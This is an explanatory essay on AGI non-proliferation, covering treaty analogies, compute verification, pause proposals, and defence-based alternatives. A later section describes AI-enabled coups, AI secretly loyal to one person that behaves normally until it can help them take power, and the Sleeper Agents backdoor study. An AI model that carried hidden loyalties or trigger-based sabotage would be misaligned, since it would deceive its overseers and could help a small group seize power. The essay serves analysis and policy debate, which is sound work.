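The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 allowed only the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 to keep such weapons. The other members promised never to acquire any and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, they got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the five to negotiate towards disarmament. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted much of the treaty together during the Cold War, which supports Hendrycks and colleagues' point that bitter rivals can cooperate against third parties.

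In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only nine have them today, including India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea, which withdrew in 2003. The treaty is just one of the reasons the number is so low. Making bomb material takes large, expensive plants. West Germany and Japan could rely on American protection, and in the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to end their weapons programmes. Sweden decided it didn't need a bomb, and South Africa dismantled the six it had built.

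So the treaty worked best on countries that could feel safe without nuclear weapons. An AGI agreement would have to restrain countries that have a stronger motive to build, because AGI would bring them income as well as military power.

### Where the comparison breaks down

AI differs from nuclear weapons in several ways that make an agreement harder:

- Weights can be copied. Inspectors can watch a country give up its enriched uranium, but they cannot confirm that it has deleted its last copy of a model.
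- Civilian and military uses overlap. Most power stations use uranium enriched to less than 5%, while bombs usually need about 90%, and inspectors can measure the difference. The same AI model can repair a hospital's software or attack it.
- Private companies lead. Governments ran the first nuclear weapons programmes themselves. The US government can promise only what it can make Anthropic, Google and OpenAI do, and foreign inspectors might learn those companies' trade secrets.
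- The amount needed keeps falling. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as its benchmark for one bomb. If that amount fell sixfold a year, as the compute needed for a given AI ability may be doing, it would be about 3 grams after five years.

AI agreements have one advantage over nuclear agreements because only a handful of companies can make advanced AI chips, while many countries can mine uranium. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude that states could track every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre or, if tracking failed, halt production.

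### How inspectors would check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the inspectors' job into checking that declared uses of AI chips follow the rules and checking that there are no large undeclared uses. These checks would take four steps.

1. States declare their chips and data centres, and developers declare what they run there.
2. Inspectors visit the sites, count the chips and install cameras and seals.
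3. Inspectors check that the chips did what the developers declared and nothing else.
4. Inspectors and intelligence agencies search for sites that nobody declared.

Sales records are a good check on the first step. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. But Epoch AI had identified the buildings that house just 15% of the chips, though it was looking only for large sites.

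The second step needs little new technology, since nuclear inspectors have used cameras and seals for decades. The third is much harder because a chip looks the same from outside whether it is answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. One approach is to attach recording devices to the network cables between groups of chips. Each device immediately stores a digital fingerprint of the passing data, so the operator can't alter the records later. Inspectors then choose some records at random, and a secured computer reruns the declared program to check whether it produces the same data. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes running these checks on machines cut off from outside networks to avoid leaking the developer's secrets.

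Random checks can need little computing power. If inspectors rerun one record in a thousand, a developer that falsifies 5,000 records has more than a 99% chance of being caught. With 100 false records, the chance is only about 10%, so the method works only if a forbidden training run is too large to fit into a few records.

Another approach is to measure the electricity a chip uses. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to one chip's power supply and trained a program to recognize permitted work. The program detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But if the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors are recording the permitted work, the program can learn to treat training as normal and miss it without any warning. At the same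 false alarm rate, 100,000 chips with a sensor each would produce over 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to combine the readings with other evidence.

### Hidden sites

Before 1991, nuclear inspectors regularly visited the facilities Iraq had declared. After the Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret weapons programme, partly at undeclared sites and partly at a site they had been inspecting.

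Koopmanschap and Barten expect that, as dangerous AI requires less compute, the search for hidden chips will be the first part of AI verification to fail. Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. A site just below that size, running at 40% of its top speed, could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about nine and a half months. Anthropic used fewer operations than that to train most of its 2026 models.

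States would depend on spies, interviews and whistleblowers to find smaller sites. Baker and colleagues consider these the methods closest to being ready, though nobody knows how well they would work. They are more likely to succeed when more people know the secret. If each member of a project has an independent 0.5% chance a year of reporting it, a project with 500 staff has a 92% chance of being exposed within a year, while one with 20 staff has a 10% chance. As AI takes over more of the research, secret projects will need fewer people and become harder to expose.

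| Step | What works in December 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Declaring chips and sites | Sales records reveal the owners of most chips | The location of most chips |
| Inspecting sites | Visits, cameras and seals | Agreement to let inspectors in |
| Checking what chips computed | Laboratory tests and designs | Devices that both sides trust, tested against determined cheats |
| Finding hidden sites | Satellites for large sites, spies and informants for small ones | A reliable way to find small sites |

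Harack, Trager and colleagues judged in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that states could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. The engineer Naci Cankaya reported in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that developers had mostly agreed on what the first working version of a verification system should include. In August 2026 they were still finishing the papers on its design and the remaining challenges.

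### A treaty to stop

The most detailed proposal for a pause comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that thinks superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want the United States and China to lead a coalition that would eventually include nearly every country. They propose these rules:

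- Nobody may train a model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations.
- Training runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations need approval and monitoring.
- Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a monitored facility.
- Nobody may do research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify.
- Members punish violations with sanctions at first, and disrupt dangerous projects if sanctions fail.

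The limit of 16 chips is consistent with the limit on training, because 16 H100s running at 40% of their top speed would need about five years to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would need only three days, so satellites alone could never enforce this treaty.

The limits are strict by today's standards. Training DeepSeek's R1, released in early 2025, took about four times as much compute as the treaty would allow. People could keep using existing models, but companies could not train new ones at that scale, possibly for decades.

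The ban on research is probably the most controversial rule. Scher and colleagues dislike it too, but argue that a limit on compute would soon fail without it. They note that a single invention, the transformer design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed for a given ability about sevenfold. They think the ban is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors could interview these people, though work on algorithms can leave little evidence.

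Scher and colleagues wanted to stop AI development before anyone trained AI that could automate much of AI research. After that, states would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. Anthropic estimates that Claude was already leading about a quarter of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, so a treaty signed now would probably need the stricter controls that Scher and colleagues hoped to avoid.

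They concede that neither government is worried enough to sign. The United States would also give up its lead, which they think is worth it to avoid extinction. Someone who puts that risk at 0.1% rather than 10% could reasonably refuse.

### A plan to slow down together

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published a less restrictive plan, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. It describes a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

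In the scenario, both countries take joint control of new chips, find nearly all the existing ones and move them to data centres that each side can inspect. Companies keep developing AI, but only up to a limit that both governments raise together. In the mid-2030s, they pause at AI about as capable as the best human experts and use it to work out how to make superintelligence safe. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* adds that developers would publish their training methods, so that companies in several countries could build similarly capable AI.

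The plan accounts for some cheating. According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten post by a contributor to the scenario, the group expects inspectors to find 98.5% of existing chips and calculates that a country would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with the remaining 1.5%. If China hid 1.5% of the 1.1 million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten attribute to it, it would have about 17,000. If each were as fast as an H100, they could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about six months, enough to secretly train a model comparable to some of 2026's best. This need not give China a decisive advantage, because the monitored companies would have far more chips for research, but it would be enough to alarm the United States if Washington found out.

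The politics of a deal may be harder than the engineering. The scenario tries to portray China realistically, and argues that China would accept because it is losing the race and would prefer a tie. But it simply assumes that American leaders choose wisely. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* objects that the terms that attract China, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up, would make the deal unacceptable in Washington. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to China like containment. Even if inspections can show whether both sides are complying, the two countries would still have to agree on who should be ahead.

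The deal could also collapse after both countries have spent years accumulating chips and knowledge. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that the race would then be much faster and more dangerous than if there had been no deal. This matters a lot to somebody who thinks the present race has a 10% chance of ending in extinction and expects a shortage of compute to keep progress gradual, but little to somebody who puts the chance at 99%.

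The AI Futures Project proposes destroying the chips added under the deal if it breaks down, for instance with off switches that each country controls in the other's data centres. That would remove much of the temptation to break out of the deal, but each side would have to trust that the switches the other controlled would work only when they were supposed to. Arms control agreements do break down, as when Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, in 2023. The treaty expired in 2026.

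### Building it together

A joint project is easier to verify in one respect. Harack and colleagues think states could already check an agreement to pool chips and staff, because members of a shared institution can see how it uses those resources. They point to the European Coal and Steel Community, through which France, West Germany and four other countries put industries essential to war under a common authority in the 1950s.

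But members of a joint project would see only what happened inside it. If the United States and China each suspected the other of running a better project at home, they would have to search for hidden chips, just as they would in a pause. Sharing the work would also teach every member how to build AGI, so if the project failed, more states might be able to build it than before.

### Could the leader promise not to use its lead?

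During long negotiations, the leading country might try to reassure its rivals unilaterally. Patell and Guest (2026) ask in *Demonstrating Restraint* how the United States could convince other countries that it would not threaten their survival, even if AI made doing so easy.

An agreement to limit who builds AGI would face two basic difficulties. A penalty that looks large today may mean little to a country that AI has made rich and dominant. Leaders and their intentions also change, so one president's sincere promise is weak evidence of what the next will do.

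Many of the usual ways to show good faith fail because an aggressive leader could use them and still profit from attacking. Suppose such a leader expects to gain 100 from crushing a rival. If it spends 30 on a gesture now, it can still collect the 100 later, so the gesture doesn't show that it is peaceful. A deposit that the leader loses only if it attacks works better, but a deposit of 30 still leaves a gain of 70 from attacking. To remove the incentive, the deposit would have to be worth more than 100, and its value would have to rise as the leader grew richer.

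Patell and Guest suggest using chips as the deposit. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The United States might try to take them back by force, but it would then have to strike the rival and the host at the same time.

More ambitious measures would make an attack impossible rather than just less worthwhile. Developers could train AI models to refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty, or engineers could build weapons that fire only in response to aggression. Nobody yet knows how to make a model refuse reliably. A rival would also have to confirm that there was no second, unrestricted model, which would again require searching for hidden data centres.

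Patell and Guest are more hopeful when the rival is uncertain, as real governments are. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 50% chance that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, a 50% chance that the United States would get it first, and a 40% chance that the United States would then use that advantage against China. Multiplied together, these put the threat at 10%. Modest steps, such as regular talks and a larger role for Congress in approving attacks, would not eliminate the risk that the United States would use its advantage. But if they halved that risk, the overall threat would fall to 5%, which might be enough to stop China from considering a preventive attack. A US promise not to use its advantage against China might also only need to last until China caught up.

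### Diplomacy by December 2026

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that they met again in September 2026. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that month, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold another dialogue in November. Wu (2026) noted in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought such steps could keep problems from escalating. The channel could help in the kind of crisis Schelling described, where each side fears the other is about to strike.

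Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. According to the US government, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) pointed out that neither side had explained how this would work. Compliance would also be very hard to check. Harack and colleagues consider rules for AI weapons among the least verifiable, even after five years of effort.

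Wider efforts have produced less specific promises. On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States and China did not sign. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) that the signatories promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026).

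None of these agreements limits who may build AGI or lets one country inspect another's data centres. Nuclear diplomacy also began with a modest step, the 1963 hotline between the United States and the Soviet Union, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed five years later. AI negotiators may not have that long. If the number of chips needed fell sixfold each year, a project that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 13 in five years, fewer than the 16 that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored.

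## Would limiting access concentrate too much power, and could better defences replace it?

Chip controls, guarded weights and treaties would all leave AGI with a few companies and governments, an outcome that someone seeking domination would also want. Amadori and colleagues explain that some plans for dominance end with non-proliferation, with the winner using its lead to stop every other AI programme by force, or its coalition pressing other states to accept limits. A government trying to prevent a catastrophe and one trying to rule the world could therefore adopt the same policies at first, and outsiders would struggle to tell them apart.

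### How AI could help a small group seize power

Rulers depend on other people's cooperation. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Gorbachev and tried to seize power. They failed within three days, partly because special forces refused to storm the parliament building in Moscow where their opponents had gathered.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this protection by replacing the soldiers and officials who might refuse. Suppose a plot needs the cooperation of 100 officers, each with an independent 95% chance of going along. The chance that all of them do is only 0.6%. If AI replaces all but five of them, the chance rises to 77%.

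An AI could also be secretly loyal to one person. Somebody with access to its training could teach it to behave normally until it had a chance to help that person take power. An army might then deploy it widely, believing it would obey the law. If the AI also helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them.

The third danger is exclusive access. A head of government or of an AI company could reserve the best model for a small group and run huge numbers of copies to plan, persuade, hack and design weapons. Limits on proliferation increase this danger, because fewer outsiders would have AI good enough to notice or resist the plot.

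Nobody has attempted such a coup, and armies still need people. The evidence for hidden loyalties is stronger. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour.

### Safeguards and their limits

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers and governments to agree on rules against using AI to seize power, and to train models to follow those rules. Auditors would check models for secret loyalties, and better security would stop insiders from tampering with them. Developers would share access to their most powerful models with several independent groups and disclose what the models can do. Governments would avoid relying on a single supplier for military AI.

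Using several suppliers helps only if their models are really different. If an order needs approval from three AI systems, and each has an independent 10% chance of being loyal to a plotter, the chance that all three are loyal to the plotter is 0.1%. If all three come from the same original model, that chance could be close to 10%.

Audits can work if the auditors get enough access. In an experiment Anthropic published in 2025, four teams tried to find a goal that its researchers had hidden in a model. The three teams that could study the weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only talk to the model failed.

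Rules are less reliable when a government doesn't accept them. In 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan cite this as an example of worrying state control over AI in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026), the dispute began when Anthropic asked for assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one in September.

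The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anyone worried about secret loyalties has reason to take that argument seriously, whatever they think of this case. But if the government removes a company's power to restrict its models, something else has to restrain the government. Courts may do so, and one in California ruled a parallel designation unconstitutional in August.

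### The cost of watching every computer

A limit that covers only the largest data centres requires little surveillance of ordinary people. Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) explains why more surveillance is needed to keep a particular ability, such as helping a novice make smallpox, away from everyone who might misuse it. The computing power needed for a given ability keeps falling, so often only a couple of years pass between when the ability needs a world-class cluster and when it runs on a gaming chip.

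Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had needed less and less uranium. Eventually, anyone with a large enough plot of land would have come under suspicion, because soil contains traces of uranium. If the amount needed fell sixfold a year, the soil in a garden ten metres square and one metre deep would contain enough for a bomb after five years.

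To enforce a similar ban on AI, the authorities would have to know what people run on their own computers. They could require every device to scan for forbidden models and report what it found. If the scanner ran on a billion computers and wrongly flagged one in 10,000, it would flag 100,000 computers whose owners had done nothing wrong.

Bostrom's paper on the vulnerable world describes an extreme form of surveillance for a world in which almost anyone could cause mass destruction. Everyone would wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, AI would analyse the recordings, and officers would respond to anything suspicious. The same system would let a government find people organising against a coup. Hendrycks and colleagues favour non-proliferation, but they also warn that AI surveillance might enable "an unshakable totalitarian regime".

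Kapoor and Narayanan describe three features that make government intervention extraordinary: it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people who are not responsible for it, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The June 2026 order that shut down Fable 5 had all three to some degree, since a government department acted over a danger it had not defined and cut off customers whom nobody had accused of anything.

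Critics of limiting access fear that each new AI ability would bring demands for more control. The United States once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. It later relaxed these controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. This precedent is a good reason to count the benefits a restriction would block, but it is a weak guide to technologies whose worst uses could kill millions.

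### Buying time for defences

Toner accepts that AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier and that terrorists would probably try them. But she argues that trying to keep the technology from terrorists indefinitely would become more invasive and less effective. She recommends building defences during the "adaptation buffer", the time between a leading developer reaching an ability and everybody else getting it.

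Modest restrictions can lengthen the buffer, and Toner supports keeping the most advanced models private for a time. Better forecasts also give defenders more time. If a developer discovers a dangerous ability in January and outsiders will have it in June, defenders get five months to prepare. If the ability had been predicted the previous October, they would get eight, without anyone restricting access.

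In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had made a similar case. They argued that limits become less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that they block good uses along with harmful ones. They grouped the alternatives into avoiding harmful uses, defending against them and remedying the damage. If hackers threatened a hospital, for example, police might deter some attacks, updated software might block others, and backups would let staff recover from the rest.

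Toner's argument covers only misuse by criminals and terrorists, not a race between great powers or AI that escapes human control. Chip controls cannot stop somebody from putting eight chips in a basement, but they might limit how many organisations can build the largest clusters. Someone could therefore accept the argument and still want very few developers at the frontier. Toner also concedes that defences might fail if AI brought several new threats within a few years.

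### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor are more strongly opposed to restrictions. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), their best-known statement, treats AI as a powerful general-purpose technology, like electricity, whose effects depend on how people and organisations adopt it. In his slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan says AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades".

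Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society more resilient, meaning better able to withstand and recover from harm from any source. Some of their proposals would help whether or not superintelligence arrives, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and help for software developers to adopt defensive AI. Others, including the release of open-weight models, might make a superintelligence harder to control. They acknowledge this and advise governments to be ready to change course.

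They also argue that non-proliferation creates single points of failure. If only a few models are permitted, thousands of products could rely on the same one, and a flaw in it would expose them all, as flaws in Windows let worms spread between computers in the 2000s. Fewer outside researchers could study the models for dangers. A country that had relied on secrecy would also be badly prepared if somebody leaked the weights or found a much cheaper way to train AI.

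Events in 2026, above all the release of GLM-5.3, have supported their claim that restrictions cannot keep an ability rare for long. But their claim that many organisations share their complete code, data and methods does not describe the leading companies well, because they keep most of these details secret.

The economic evidence on slow adoption mostly supports Kapoor and Narayanan so far. They write that even the journalist Derek Thompson, who disagrees with them about AI's dangers, accepted that growth was average, unemployment was below 5% and employment was rising in some apparently vulnerable jobs. Lee Vinsel wrote in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (November 2026) that people were adopting generative AI in "the most normal way imaginable". But national averages can hide large effects on particular workers. Claude's growing role in Anthropic's own research also suggests that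 adoption has been very fast inside AI companies, where an intelligence explosion would begin.

Slow adoption is also bad for defence. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change. A hacker can use a new model on the day of its release, while a hospital may take years to replace its old computers.

The premise most in doubt is that automated searches for software flaws favour defenders. For years, anyone could download tools that found flaws far faster than people could, and defenders benefited because they had better access to their own systems. But GLM-5.3 can use a published fix to create an attack before users install the fix. Steve Blank argued in *Anthropic Mythos* (April 2026) that AI had shifted the advantage towards attackers. Kapoor and Narayanan now accept that AI might upset the balance and that schools, hospitals and power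 grids will be at real risk.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan maintain their main position. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to stay widely available, but think institutions will limit how fast it changes society. They report that expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers by leading AI agents. But the weaknesses that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models helped to find in encryption show that AI can already produce important original results in some fields, particularly where people can check the answers.

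### Project Glasswing as a test

Project Glasswing is the best example so far of defenders getting a powerful ability first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (May 2026) reports that Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. A release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of fixes. Mythos Preview also helped a bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

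Open-source software, whose code anyone can use and volunteers often maintain, benefited much less. By late May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had repaired 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down.

The public record had not improved much by November. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that the security company VulnCheck counted 37,966 findings and 217 repairs. Only about 0.6% of the findings had been repaired, but most had never reached a maintainer. Without duplicates and withdrawn reports, Anthropic's public list contained 5,276 flaws, and maintainers had repaired about 4% of them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that Anthropic had recorded nearly 12,000 new findings since September but only 15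 more repairs.

These figures understate what the project achieved because, as Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Glasswing*, they leave out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products. But the figures for findings may overstate the model's ability. Poireault writes that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports and concluded that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, and criticises Anthropic for withholding details. If he is right about the model, restricting it gave defenders less of a head start than Anthropic believed.

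Early access seems to have helped most where the people who found a flaw could also repair it. Anthropic says companies using a public Claude model to check their own code repaired over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. For volunteer maintainers, checking reports and writing repairs matters more than finding more flaws. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes GitHub's pilot with Microsoft, which reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects.

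### Defending bodies, hospitals and power grids

In biology, defenders can intervene at several points between the planning of an attack and an epidemic. Companies that make DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences, though an attacker will look for a supplier that doesn't check. Governments can restrict hazardous materials, monitor sewage and hospitals for new diseases, and stockpile protective equipment. Toner also suggests vaccines and drugs that work against whole families of viruses.

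Some of these defences work even if nobody knows which disease to expect. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. If masks and cleaner air each cut transmission by 45%, the number falls to 3 × 0.55 × 0.55, or about 0.9, and the outbreak shrinks. But an attacker could choose a more contagious disease or release several at once, and people might not wear the masks.

Better AI would not remove all the delays. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but regulators did not authorise it until December, after large trials. An AI that designed the vaccine in an hour would have saved very little of that time, while faster trials and spare factories would have saved more.

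Infrastructure needs ways to keep working after an attack succeeds. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers restored it within hours, largely by going to substations and operating the switches by hand. A grid without manual controls, or staff who know how to use them, would have recovered more slowly.

AI can also watch for attacks. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) describes models that learn what normal activity looks like and flag unusual behaviour, such as card fraud. But governments may not pay for such defences. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience depends on many agencies and businesses working together, and that the US federal government is not known for doing this well. This is a serious weakness, because better defences need action from thousands of organisations, whereas a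 single order can ban a company's model.

### What would make each approach fail?

Whether better defences would be enough depends on the offence-defence balance. Suppose a hospital's software has 1,000 flaws, any of which would let an attacker in, and an attacker's AI has an independent 10% chance of finding each. If defenders repair 95% of the flaws, the attacker still has more than a 99% chance of finding at least one of the remaining 50. If defenders repair all but one, the chance falls to 10%. Repairing most of the flaws therefore helps little unless attackers tend to find the same flaws as defenders, or the hospital has further defences behind its software.

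If nobody could stop an attack or recover from it, no amount of spending on resilience would be enough. Only restricting access would help, for as long as the restriction held. Its value would depend on the people who still had access. Suppose it cut the yearly risk of a catastrophic attack by outsiders from 5% to 1%, but raised the risk of an insider seizing power from 1% to 6%. If both outcomes were equally bad, the restriction would make things worse. Strong courts, audits and rival centres of power might keep the second risk to 2%, and the restriction would then be worth having.

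### Few developers, many users

A few developers could build AGI and sell access to it widely. They could cut off criminals because they would keep the weights, while journalists, opposition parties and smaller countries could use nearly the same AI as the powerful. The leading American companies already work roughly this way, although the June shutdown of Fable 5 shows how quickly users can lose access.

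The arrangement does little about models that developers keep for themselves. Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, warns that rules focused on releases miss some of the most serious future risks, which might come from companies' internal use of AI. Governments could require developers to tell a legislature and independent auditors about any much stronger internal model and let them test it. Otherwise, a rule meant to delay dangerous releases could lengthen the period in which only a company's leaders have its best AI.

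### Several holders that check one another

Having several holders would make it harder for any one of them to seize power, but each would add a risk of attack or theft. A rough formula for the combined yearly risk is

*an* + *s*/*n*

Here *n* is the number of holders, *a* is the risk that each adds, and *s* is the risk that a single holder would use AI to seize power. The formula assumes that this second risk falls in proportion to the number of holders. If *s* is 2%, the results are:

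| Number of holders | Total risk if each adds 0.1% | Total risk if each adds 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.4% |
| 10 | 1.2% | 10.2% |
| 20 | 2.1% | 20.1% |

The inputs are invented, but they show why a few holders could be safer than one or very many. The risk is lowest with four or five holders if they are careful, and with one or two if they are ten times as dangerous. The holders also have to be independent of one another, because five companies that all obey the same president may provide little more protection against a coup than one.

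### Limits that expire

The software industry already keeps newly discovered security flaws secret for a limited time. According to Anthropic, the convention is to wait 90 days before publishing a flaw, or about 45 days after a fix becomes available if that comes sooner. The wait gives the software's maker time to fix the flaw, and the deadline discourages it from delaying. Governments could similarly restrict a model with dangerous abilities for a year and fund specific defences to be ready when the year ends.

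An expiry date doesn't guarantee that a power will end. The Patriot Act of 2001 set many new American surveillance powers to expire after four years, but Congress made most of them permanent in 2006. A limit on AI would be harder to extend by habit if each renewal required a new vote and public evidence that the defences were not ready.

The hardest case is an ability with no foreseeable defence. If two years of work produced no defence against a certain kind of engineered virus, letting the limit lapse would be reckless. But if the government kept renewing the limit while the necessary computing power became cheaper, enforcement would become permanent and increasingly invasive, which Toner wants to avoid.
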